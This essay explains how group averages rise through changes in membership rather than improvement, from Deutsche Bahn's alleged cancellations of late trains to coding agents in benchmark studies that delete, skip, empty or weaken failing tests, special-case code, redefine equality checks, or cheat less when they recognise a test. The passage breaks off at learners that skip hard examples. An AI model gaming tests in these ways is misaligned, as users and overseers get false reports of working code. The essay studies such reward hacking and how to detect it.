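# How optimizers raise a group average by changing who is in the group

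## How an average can rise when no member improves

A group metric is an average or a rate computed over the members of a set, such as a school's mean exam mark, a hospital's survival rate, the share of a program's tests that pass, or the share of a railway's trains that arrive on time. It can rise when no member has improved, because some of the worst members left, some good ones joined, or somebody stopped counting the bad ones. People usually take a rise as a sign that the members are doing better. The difference matters most when whoever wants the number to go up also has some control over what is in the set, which is common.

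Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, has a metric of this kind. A long-distance train counts as on time if it arrives less than six minutes late, as DW explained in *How Germany's Deutsche Bahn aims to fix chronic delays* (2025). According to Deutsche Bahn's *Quality and security*, the company compares scheduled with actual arrival times "for every performed train/bus run". A cancelled train is not a performed run, so the company leaves it out of the rate.

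In 2025 the news weekly Der Spiegel reported that the company was exploiting this. Upper management had allegedly approved cancelling long-distance trains to raise the punctuality figures, according to NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst*. Logan describes two of the magazine's cases in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*. On 16 September the company cancelled the ICE 616, a high-speed train from Munich to Hamburg, citing "short-notice staff shortages", but the reason given in internal group chats was punctuality. On 11 September it cancelled a late ICE at Cologne. Staff told the magazine that both trains then continued to their destinations without passengers.

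Deutsche Bahn denied embellishing its data, telling NPR in a written statement that Der Spiegel had relied on "chat messages between dispatchers" rather than the data used in the statistics. According to Logan, the company also denied to Der Spiegel that it generally cancels late but serviceable trains to improve its figures, though it conceded that it sometimes cancels a service early when that makes sense for the company. It defended the two September decisions as discretionary and justified because passengers had other trains to take. A spokesperson added that the company also had to limit delays to other trains.

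Both sides accept that cancelled trains fall outside the rate and that the company cancelled these two. They disagree about why and how often. Mario Reiß, who chairs the train drivers' union GDL, called the practice an "open secret" among railway staff, according to osna.fm's *Train Punctuality*, but he is hardly neutral, since his union had been on strike against the company the year before.

Deutsche Bahn had reason to care about its punctuality rate. Its *Punctuality* describes the rate as the most important indicator of quality in rail operations, and operating staff must put punctuality ahead of everything except safety. In March 2025 the company forecast a long-distance rate of 65 to 70% for the year, but the result was 60.1%. Patrick Schnieder, the transport minister, told a parliamentary committee on 24 September 2025 that bonuses should depend far more on punctuality, according to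 the minutes in the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 7. Sitzung* (2025). If anyone was cancelling trains to raise the rate, it still remained low. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung, in *Nach wie vor nahezu jeder zweite Fernzug unpünktlich* (2026), reported that almost half of long-distance trains were still late in November 2026, against a target of at least 60% on time.

The effect of cancelled trains on the punctuality rate is easier to establish than anyone's motives. In the first half of 2026, about 8% of long-distance trains were cancelled for all or part of their route, three percentage points more than a year earlier, dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsche Bahn* (2026). *In Germany, Deutsche Bahn train cancellations rise to a two-year high* (2026) gives a punctuality rate of 58.7% for the same months and a cancellation rate of 12% for the first half of 2024, when strikes pushed it up.

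Two terms help here. The at-risk population is everyone or everything that could have entered the measured group, in this case all the scheduled trains. Coverage is the share of the intended set that somebody actually counted, attempted or served. Multiplying the published rate by coverage gives a rough figure for the whole timetable, with a cancelled train scored as a failure:

| First half of | On time, among trains that ran | Fully or partly cancelled | On time, among all scheduled trains (rough) |
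|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62.7% | 12% | 55% |
| 2025 | 63.4% | 5% | 60% |
| 2026 | 58.7% | 8% | 54% |

The last column assumes that the published rate left out every train in the third column. This is too simple, since a train that covered half its route may have counted for that half. Even so, the two measures changed quite differently. Between 2024 and 2025, the published rate barely moved, while the rough estimate of a passenger's chance of getting the scheduled train on time rose by about five points, mainly because the strikes ended. The following year, the published rate fell by 4.7 points and the rough estimate by about six. These differences can arise without manipulation, because a rate calculated only from the trains that ran leaves out cancellations, whatever their cause.

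### Changing the scores and changing the set

Write xᵢ for the score of member i and n for the number of members. The group metric is then

M = (1/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

For a punctuality rate or a pass rate, each score is 1 or 0 and M is the share of ones. An optimizer is anything that pushes M upwards, such as a manager with a bonus, a company or a learning algorithm. It can raise the x's, as the metric's designers intended, or it can change which x's go into the sum, and n along with them.

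*Membership* means which people, tests or cases are in the set when someone computes the metric. *Membership manipulation* means raising the metric by changing membership in a way the metric's designers did not intend. The term does not imply a conscious aim. A learning algorithm that tries many policies and keeps the ones with the best average may end up with one that drives away the worst cases, without containing anything like a plan to do so.

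Membership manipulation is one form of reward hacking, which in AI research means scoring highly on a measure by a route its designers did not intend. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is roughly the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. The law also covers cases where the membership stays the same but the scores are false, as when a teacher corrects pupils' answers before handing in the papers. Membership manipulation can leave every score accurate, so an auditor who checks the scores one by one will find nothing wrong.

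An optimizer can raise a group average in five basic ways without improving any member, and a railway can illustrate all of them. The simplest is to remove members that lower the average, as a railway does when it cancels a late train, or a coding agent does when it deletes a failing test. An optimizer can also add members that easily score well. A few dozen short shuttle runs a day on a quiet branch line would raise a national punctuality rate without making any existing train faster.

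An optimizer can also raise a group's average by moving members to another group. *Zuverlässigkeit und Pünktlichkeit 2022*, from VBB, the transport association for Berlin and Brandenburg, counts a train as cancelled if it is more than 59 minutes late, or if its delay exceeds the interval between trains on its line. The rule is reasonable, since a train that late is of little use to the people who were waiting for it. But if an operator combined such a rule with a punctuality rate that excluded cancelled trains, the worst delays would automatically drop out of the rate.

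The fourth move is to leave members where they are but not count them. For example, a school can exempt a pupil from an exam while the pupil stays in the class. In 2025, mobil.nrw, the regional transport service in North Rhine-Westphalia, stopped counting planned and agreed cancellations against a line's reliability score, and it now shows them separately. It does this openly and gives the reason that replacement buses carry the passengers when construction closes the track. The two empty ICE trains are partly an example too. If the staff's account is right, the trains still ran, and only their place in the statistics changed.

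Finally, an optimizer can wait for the results and then choose which set to report. Deutsche Bahn has a second long-distance measure, the share of passengers who finished their whole booked journey less than 15 minutes late, which takes cancellations and missed connections into account. Deutsche Bahn's *Development in the year under review* gives this figure as 65.5% for 2025, against 60.1% for trains. A press office could make the service look more punctual by quoting only the passenger figure, but the company publishes both together.

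The passenger measure also provides a weak check on Der Spiegel's allegation. If the company had been cancelling late trains on a large scale, we would expect the train rate to fall less than the passenger rate. From 2024 to 2025, it fell more, by 2.4 points compared with 1.9. This is only slight evidence in the company's favour, because strikes had already made 2024 a bad year for passengers.

Choosing a group's members afterwards is closely related to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole set by the members that remain after failures drop out. An investor makes this error by judging a fund company's record from the average return of the funds it still offers, when the company has closed its worst ones. The mistake is the investor's, whether the company closed those funds for good reasons or because it knew how investors read averages.

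### The arithmetic of leaving and joining

Suppose that member i leaves and nothing else changes. The sum of the scores was nM. It becomes nM − xᵢ, and there are now n − 1 members to divide it among. The change in the mean is therefore

(nM − xᵢ)/(n − 1) − M = (M − xᵢ)/(n − 1)

When a member leaves a group, the mean rises if that member scored below it, and the lower the score, the larger the rise. Adding a newcomer with score x to a group of n members with mean M changes the mean by (x − M)/(n + 1), so any newcomer who scores above M raises the mean.

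Removing a weak member has the same effect on a group's average as raising that member to the average of the others. A school may need years of extra teaching to bring one struggling pupil up to the level of the rest of the class, and the teaching may not work, but it can keep the pupil out of the exam by filling in a form. An optimizer that aims only to raise the average will choose whichever option takes less effort.

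By the same formula, if 600 of 1,000 trains are on time, cancelling one late train raises the on-time rate by 0.6/999, or about 0.06 of a percentage point. Gaining a full point takes 17 such cancellations. Deutsche Bahn runs far more than 1,000 long-distance trains a month, so cancelling two in September 2025 cannot have visibly changed its monthly rate. Those cancellations could matter as evidence of a habit, but the habit would have to be widespread to be detectable in the published figures.

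In practice members come and go at the same time, and the scores of those who stay change too. It helps to split the change in the average into parts. Compare an old group with a new one, and sort everyone into stayers, who are in both, leavers, who are only in the old group, and entrants, who are only in the new one. Let l be the leavers' share of the old group and e the entrants' share of the new group. Write S₀ and S₁ for the stayers' old and new averages, L₀ for the leavers' old average and E₁ for the entrants' new one. Then

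old mean = (1 − l)S₀ + lL₀ = S₀ − l(S₀ − L₀)

new mean = (1 − e)S₁ + eE₁ = S₁ + e(E₁ − S₁)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

change in the mean = (S₁ − S₀) + e(E₁ − S₁) + l(S₀ − L₀)

The first term is the improvement of the stayers, the people who were in the group throughout. The other two make up the composition effect, the part of the change in the average that comes from changes in membership. The entrants' term is positive if entrants score above the stayers, and the leavers' term is positive if leavers scored below the stayers.

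In a class of ten, eight pupils score 70 and two score 40, so the mean is 640/10 = 64. If the two weak pupils do not sit the next exam and the other eight score the same as before, the mean rises to 70. The stayers' change is zero, there are no entrants, and the leavers' term is 0.2 × (70 − 40) = 6, which accounts for the whole rise. If the two pupils leave one at a time, the first departure adds about 2.7 points and the second about 3.3. The second adds more because the mean has already risen further above 40 and fewer pupils remain to share the gain. To get the same six points by teaching, the school would have to raise both weak pupils' scores by 30 marks each, or everyone's by six.

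A change in composition can also hide a decline. If the eight stayers slip from 70 to 68, the two weak pupils leave, and two newcomers score 78, the new mean is (8 × 68 + 2 × 78)/10 = 70. The mean still rises from 64 to 70, as before, even though every pupil who took both exams did worse. The terms are −2 for the stayers, +2 for the entrants and +6 for the leavers.

The split divides up the change in the average but doesn't show what caused it, because a departure can change the scores of those who stay. Deutsche Bahn makes roughly this argument about other trains. Taking a late ICE off a crowded line may let several trains behind it arrive on time, and that benefit would appear in the stayers' term as a real improvement. The argument is reasonable for railways in general, but it fits the two September cases less well if the trains did continue to their destinations empty. An empty train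 still takes up track, although it can skip its stops and wait in a siding.

The calculation requires the leavers' old scores and a way to match people across the two dates. If an organisation publishes only the two means, 64 and 70, outsiders cannot tell whether the rise came from good teaching or from a shorter list of candidates.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Moving a member from one group to another can raise the average of both, even though no member's value changes. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} have means of 2.5 and 7. Moving the 5 to the first set produces {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9}, which have means of 3 and 7.5.

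Moving the 5 raised both group averages because it was below the average of the group it left and above the average of the group it joined. That is the only condition, so the number moved need not be the lowest in its old group or the highest in its new one. The nine numbers still add up to 45 and average 5. But the plain average of the two group means rises from 4.75 to 5.25, so a head office that grades its regions by their averages, and then averages the grades, can record progress from a transfer alone.

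The Will Rogers phenomenon takes its name from a joke that migrants who left Oklahoma for California during the Great Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. People credit the joke to the comedian Will Rogers, but the attribution appeared only decades after his death. Alvan Feinstein, an American clinician, brought the name into medicine. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung-cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients were more likely to be alive after six months, both overall and in each of the three main stages doctors use to grade how far a tumour has spread, which seemed to show that treatment had improved.

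But the later patients had also been through many new kinds of scan. The scans picked up small spreads of the tumour that doctors in the 1950s would have missed, so doctors classified some patients as late-stage instead of early-stage. These patients had a worse outlook than the others in the early stage but a better one than the others in the late stage, so moving them raised survival in both groups.

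Suppose that doctors class 100 patients as early-stage and another 100 as late-stage. Of the early-stage patients, 80 have a confined tumour, and 72 of them survive six months. The other 20 have a hidden spread, and 12 of them survive. Survival is therefore 84% in the early stage, compared with 30% in the late stage. A scanner then finds the hidden spread, and doctors reclassify those 20 patients as late-stage. Early-stage survival rises to 72 of 80, or 90%, and late-stage survival rises to 42 of 120, or 35%, even though 114 of the 200 patients survive, as before.

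Moving patients between stages cannot raise survival for all patients together, but overall survival had also risen in Feinstein's data. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells attributed this to earlier diagnosis, which meant that the six-month survival period began earlier in the disease and more patients lived to the end of it. When the researchers regrouped everyone by symptoms, which a new scanner does not alter, the two sets of patients survived at similar rates.

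The doctors wanted better diagnoses and got them, and the misleading survival figures were an unintended by-product. The case shows that a composition effect on its own is not evidence of manipulation.

### Totals, minimums and empty sets

If the metric is the sum of the scores instead of their average, removing member i changes it by −xᵢ, which is a loss whenever the score is positive. The class of ten has a total of 640, which falls to 560 without the two weak pupils, so a school judged on its total has a reason to keep them.

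Any newcomer with a positive score raises a total, however low the score. Five extra pupils who get 10 marks each would raise the class total from 640 to 690 but lower the mean from 64 to 46. An optimizer that targets a total can therefore raise it by adding large numbers of poor or trivial members. Adding members raises an average only if the newcomers' mean score is higher than the existing mean.

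Whether a total protects weak members also depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 50 from every mark makes a bare pass worth zero and leaves the eight stronger pupils with 20 each and the two weaker ones with −10 each. Removing the weaker two then raises the total from 140 to 160. Shifting the scale doesn't change how much an average gains when someone is removed, but it can reverse the incentive under a total. If a punctual train scores 1 and a late one scores 0, cancelling a late train leaves the total unchanged, so the operator neither gains nor loses. But it reduces the number of late trains, so a railway that measured delays by counting late trains could reduce them by running fewer trains.

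Judging a group by its worst member doesn't prevent this either. The lowest mark in the class rises from 40 to 70 when the two weakest pupils leave. A rule that every member must pass has much the same weakness. Programmers commonly require all of a program's tests to pass before they accept a change. In logic, a statement about all members of a set is false only if some member is a counterexample. An empty set has no counterexamples, so "all tests pass" is true even of a test suite with no tests. Logicians call this vacuous truth.

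Deleting a test can never turn "all tests pass" from true to false, and deleting the last failing test always turns it from false to true. The pass rate, however, is undefined when no tests are left, because it is 0/0. The code that computes it may then stop with an error or treat "no failures" as success, depending on how it was written.

### When a change of membership is legitimate

A group's membership sometimes has to change. If a test checks that a shop's website adds a tax that parliament has since abolished, the test is wrong, and a programmer who deletes it improves the suite and rightly raises the pass rate. A surgeon at a small hospital who refers a difficult case to a specialist centre also raises the small hospital's survival rate by (M − xᵢ)/(n − 1). Turning the patient away would raise it by the same amount, so the increase doesn't show which the surgeon did.

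Cutting trains from a timetable to improve punctuality is a borderline case. When Schnieder presented his plans to the Bundestag committee, Wolfgang Wiehle, a member for the AfD party, asked whether the company would thin out its timetable to make it more reliable, and remarked that experts sometimes say it must. Running fewer trains on overloaded track would probably reduce delays for the remaining ones. Their passengers would benefit, but people who relied on the removed trains would be worse off. Few would call the change manipulation if the company announced it early enough for people to plan around it. Cancelling the same train on the day because it is already late is harder to defend, even though it has a similar effect on the punctuality rate.

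A rule that excludes some cases from an average can be harmless in itself and still be open to abuse. mobil.nrw states that cancellations do not affect its punctuality figures because it scores them separately. By cancelling trains that would have run late, an operator would improve its punctuality score but lower its reliability score, and anyone who looked at both could see the exchange. The danger is greater where money or public attention depends on only one of the two scores.

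Whether a change counts as manipulation depends on what the metric's designers wanted to know, which they have not always said. It usually helps to ask whether the optimizer would have made the same change if the metric gave no credit for it. The programmer would still delete the test for the abolished tax. It also helps to ask what happened to the member who left. The referred patient could reasonably be expected to do better at the specialist centre, while the patient the surgeon turned away may have had no operation. Deutsche Bahn answered this question for the September cancellations by saying that passengers had other trains to take. Someone with the booking data could check that by looking at when the passengers of the ICE 616 got to Hamburg.

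## Coding agents that delete or weaken failing tests

A test suite is a collection of small programs that check a larger one. Each test runs part of the main program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a shop's website might put two books at 10 euros each in a basket and check that the total is 20 euros. Programmers usually run the whole suite after every change, because a fix in one place often breaks something in another.

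A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. A user gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Often the user asks only that all the tests pass. Developers also reward models during training for solutions that pass tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, and points out that training reinforces cheating when it succeeds.

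A coding agent can usually edit the tests as well as the program. If 90 of 100 tests pass, the agent can use one command to delete the ten that fail. This raises the pass rate from 90% to 100% but leaves the faults those tests detected in the program. The whole rise is a composition effect, because the 90 stayers passed both before and after the deletion, and the leavers' term is 0.1 × (1 − 0), or ten percentage points.

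### Changing the tests and changing the code

Deleting a failing test is the crudest method. An agent can also mark the test as skipped, which most testing tools allow, so that it stays in the file but does not run. Or it can make the test check nothing, by removing the comparison inside it or replacing it with one that is always true.

| What the agent does about the ten failing tests | What the test report then shows | What has changed |
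|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 90 of 90 pass | The set of tests |
| Skips them | 90 pass, 10 skipped | The set of tests that run |
| Empties them | 100 of 100 pass | The set of checks inside the tests |
| Special-cases the code | 100 of 100 pass | The code, but only for the inputs in the tests |
| Repairs the program | 100 of 100 pass | The code, for all inputs |

Deleting, skipping or emptying a test changes what the suite counts, so it is membership manipulation when the suite's designers did not intend it. Special-casing means writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, such as a rule that two books at 10 euros cost 20, in a program that cannot add up any other basket. This is reward hacking but not membership manipulation, because every check is still in the suite and the program passes it.

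An agent can also weaken a test, for example by replacing "the total is 20" with "the total is a number". This has the same effect as removing the test and adding an easier one. Weakened and emptied tests are harder to notice than deleted ones because the report still counts 100 tests, so a reviewer has to read the tests to find the change.

These tricks are older than language models. GenProg, a program-repair tool from around 2009, made random changes to a faulty program, kept the variants that did best on the tests, and repeated the process. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a faulty sorting program put its output in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no items in the wrong order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted the file, so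 the scoring code had nothing to compare the output with and gave it a perfect score. Because its changes were random, GenProg could not have planned either trick.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

It is hard to count how often agents tamper with tests on ordinary tasks, because a passing test suite looks much the same whether or not the agent repaired the program. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by building tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. They took two established coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. LiveCodeBench consists of short algorithmic puzzles, while SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, where a fix may involve several files.

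The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other, for example by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. For SWE-bench, they also ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the untouched code, and threw out any task that either passed.

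The agents had instructions to put the specification first, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by violating the specification or the instructions, so its pass rate was also its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

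These headline rates cover every way of exploiting the tests, not only editing them. Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts:

- modifying the tests;
- special-casing the code for them;
- redefining the "equals" operator, so that a comparison comes out true whatever the values are;
- recording hidden information, such as how many times a function has run, in order to give different answers to the same question.

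A language model then sorted the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, cheated by modifying tests in over 79% of their classified cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

GPT-5 cheated on more of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks than Claude Opus 4.1 did, but it seems to have edited the tests less often. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks, so if at least 79% of those cheats were test edits, it edited tests on at least about 40% of the tasks. For GPT-5, the other three methods together account for more than 42% of the cheats, which leaves at most 58% for test edits, or at most about 31% of the tasks. These estimates are rough, partly because the classification pooled runs from two different set-ups.

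The one-off tasks probably produced more cheating because they are easier to cheat on. Code can pass a test that has a wrong expected value by returning that value for that input, and the OpenAI models mostly did this. Cheating is harder when the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input, because no straightforward code can return both.

### What brought the rate down

Hiding the tests from the agents reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, since an agent cannot edit or special-case a test it cannot see, but it lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. As a compromise, the researchers made the tests read-only, letting the agents see them but undoing any edits before scoring. Legitimate performance recovered, and the change worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing. Keeping the set of tests fixed stopped agents from changing which tests were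 in it, but they could still use other kinds of reward hacking, such as special-casing tests and redefining operators.

The effect of stricter prompts varied widely. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only from over 85% to 33%. Even the loosest prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to modify the tests. The strictest added instructions to evaluate the tests critically, stop if one was flawed, and not try to shape the code around it. The reductions were much smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 55% and 50%.

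Other evidence also suggests that instructions alone are unreliable. Rogero reproduces figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a task on which a model reward-hacked 80% of the time in 2025. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the designer likely intended.

Letting agents report a problem instead of solving the task worked better, at least for some models. In the standard set-up, an agent whose solution failed got a list of the failed tests and another try. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that flagged it for human intervention.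 On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to report a broken task. That cannot be the main explanation for Opus 4.1's cheating, because it had the same option and often did not use it.

Cheating was harder to detect afterwards than to prevent. Language models that read the transcripts detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. Some of the missed cases included a plausible excuse. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 cited "backward compatibility" as its reason for making the code prefer the outdated settings it was supposed to stop using.

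### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from the summer of 2025, and later models have done better on similar tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on the company's own set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

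A small study of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gives a reason for caution about such improvements. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that the model took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured rate will be lower than its rate in real work. The study took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

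It is also unclear whether cheating rises or falls as models become more capable. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero surveys several other measurements and finds mixed results. Almost all of these figures cover shortcuts in general, so they do not show whether agents are deleting fewer tests or have switched to other ways of cheating.

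### Ordinary tasks and real projects

Agents seem to tamper with tests much less when a task has an honest solution, as most do, than when it is impossible. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could edit both the file of test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers automatically flagged any case in which an agent edited or deleted either file, then checked the flagged cases by hand.

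On the 145 well-posed problems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never touched the test files. Google's Gemini CLI modified a test file before testing on one problem (0.7%) and deleted the test files on five others (3.4%), but only after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had probably learned to clean up its own test files, and they did not count the deletions as reward hacking. An automatic check for edits is easy to run and catches every deletion, but someone still has to look at when the deletion happened and whether it affected the score.

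The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. None of the agents edited these tests either, but Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of the problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Flawed tests therefore prompted cheating in this experiment too, but a detector that looks for test edits cannot catch hard-coding.

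In real projects, agents may delete fewer tests than people do. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese (2026) analysed 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review before accepting them) from 391 Java projects. The odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23 to 49% lower if a coding agent had helped with it than if it showed no sign of one. Agent-supported pull requests also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often.

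The low deletion rate is good evidence that agents don't routinely strip test suites in finished work. But the sample contains only merged pull requests. It excludes any change that a reviewer rejected because an agent had deleted failing tests, so survivorship bias may be hiding some of the behaviour. A low deletion rate could also mean that agents fail to remove obsolete tests.

Session records can show what agents do before review. In 2026 the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions for behaviours including "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens the checks on its own work without permission. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions in a public collection contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Monitor evasion includes skipping a required review as well as disabling tests, so the rate of serious test-disabling must be lower than 2%. In some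 sessions the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

Agents in these sessions often justified leaving tests out by saying that the failures were old or unrelated to their changes. This is sometimes true, and an agent can easily check by running the same test on the code from before it started, but agents seldom do. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in several stages, looked at 321 cases where an agent's own test run failed. The agent had first run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of them, or 7%.

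### Tests that check nothing

An agent can also raise a pass rate by adding tests that cannot fail. If 90 of 100 tests pass, adding 100 empty tests raises the rate from 90% to 95% (190 of 200). If every test must pass, adding empty tests doesn't help while another test is failing. But when the agent has to write tests for its own work, it is more certain to pass with an empty test than with a real one, which might expose a fault.

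*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on a library for numerical computing. Nearly all the tasks required a new feature and tests for it. A run succeeded if every test in the final suite passed, including those the agent had written. Because agents could exploit this rule, two language models audited all 1,393 runs for new tests that would pass whatever the code did, new tests that never used the requested feature, old tests that the agent had weakened, and changes with no real content.

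For five of the seven agents, the audit found such behaviour in at most 1.5% of the runs on which it reached a verdict. The exceptions were the agents using Gemini 3.1, at 5.4%, and Qwen3, at 17.0%. Their main fault was tests that could not fail, at 17.9% and 25.5% respectively. These rates are higher than the overall rates, perhaps because the judges reached verdicts on different numbers of runs. Yan and Kjolstad therefore treat the two agents' reported success rates, 31.7% and 22.1%, as loose upper limits on their true success rates.

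The low rates for the other five agents are weaker evidence than they look, because the task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite. An agent that obeyed never saw a failing test and had little reason to weaken one.

An empty test is not always a sign of gaming, either. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. They then replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful and ran the tests again. Any test that still passed was empty, because it passed whether or not the function worked. They checked the human-written tests the same way.

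| Author of the tests | Vacuous tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.5% | 82% |
| Cursor | 12.3% | 78% |
| Codex | 8.1% | 72% |
| Human programmers | 10.7% | 63% |

On average, the agents' vacuous-test rate was half a percentage point lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. There is therefore no evidence here that agents write more vacuous tests than people do, and their suites caught more of the small bugs the researchers planted. However, when Pasternak and colleagues read the reasoning from 675 Codex runs, they found 75 in which the final tests kept a faulty standard of correctness. In some of these, the agent had weakened a check until it no longer established what it was supposed to.

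When an agent passes tests it wrote itself, that is limited evidence that its program works. In *FeatureArc*, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 713 stages that followed a failed stage. Only 24.5% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

### Obsolete tests and inconvenient ones

Sometimes a failing test should be deleted, such as one that checks for a tax that has been abolished. An agent that never changed tests would be bad at maintaining software, even though no one could accuse it of cheating this way.

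Not all of the cheating on impossible tasks did damage. To make one task impossible, the researchers altered a test from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, so that it required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment correctly explaining why the two had to be the same. Zhong and colleagues counted this as cheating because the agent's instructions were to stop and report such a test, not change it. By that standard they were right, but the edit corrected the planted error and improved the test suite. They put such edits in the same category as edits that make a sound test useless, so the 79% figure measures disobedience more reliably than damage.

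The agent was right about Python classes, but such edits are still worth counting because a user who has forbidden changes to the tests may know something the agent does not. An agent that edits the file and announces that all tests pass has made a decision it could have left to the user by reporting the problem.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied how well agents can tell which tests are out of date. They collected 314 past changes to ten Java projects. For each change, they gave an agent the updated program with the old tests, then compared the tests the agent changed with those the developers had changed. They sorted the affected tests into breaking tests, which fail after the change, and stale tests, which still pass but no longer properly check the new behaviour. They also checked whether agents added new tests where the developers had.

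All seven combinations of agent and model had overall F1 scores between 45.7% and 49.4%. F1 runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if an agent finds most of the right tests and changes few wrong ones. The agents averaged about 60% on breaking tests but only 36% on stale ones. They also tended to change too many tests, with an average of 3.6 where the developers had changed only one.

One change to jsoup, a library for reading web pages, shows why coding agents can miss stale tests. The developers altered how the program indents its output. Three tests in different parts of the project failed, and Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, OpenCode, fixed all of them. A fourth test stripped line breaks before comparing the output, so it passed whatever the layout. The developers rewrote it, but none of the three agents did. Shang and colleagues conclude that agents overlook stale tests that still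 pass because they work in a loop of running tests and fixing failures.

The benchmark doesn't directly measure whether agents can tell an obsolete test from an inconvenient one. Agents were told that the program was already up to date and that they couldn't change it, so a failing test could only mean that the test needed attention. The impossible tasks didn't require this judgment either, because agents were told to follow the specification over the tests. In ordinary work, a failure can mean that either the test or the program is wrong, and the agent has to decide which.

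Still, the reliance on failures is a bad sign. An obsolete test can fail, but so can a sound test that has caught a bug, and an agent that goes mainly by failures cannot tell them apart. It also has no reason to remove an obsolete test that passes. If agents maintained a suite this way for years, it could lose sound tests that caught bugs and accumulate obsolete ones that still passed.

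## Learning systems that skip hard examples

A coding agent that deletes a failing test is usually doing something its user did not want, but some machine-learning methods leave out hard cases by design, often for good reasons. A training algorithm can skip hard examples, and a trained model can decline to answer hard questions.

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its output on an example is from the right answer. The training algorithm normally reduces the average loss over all the training examples, so this average is a group metric for which lower is better.

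### Letting the learner choose its examples

Suppose that the learner may also give each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and that it minimises the weighted sum of the losses ℓᵢ:

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Losses are never negative, so the lowest possible weighted sum is zero, and the learner can reach it without learning anything by setting every example's weight to zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help much, because the weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the easiest example.

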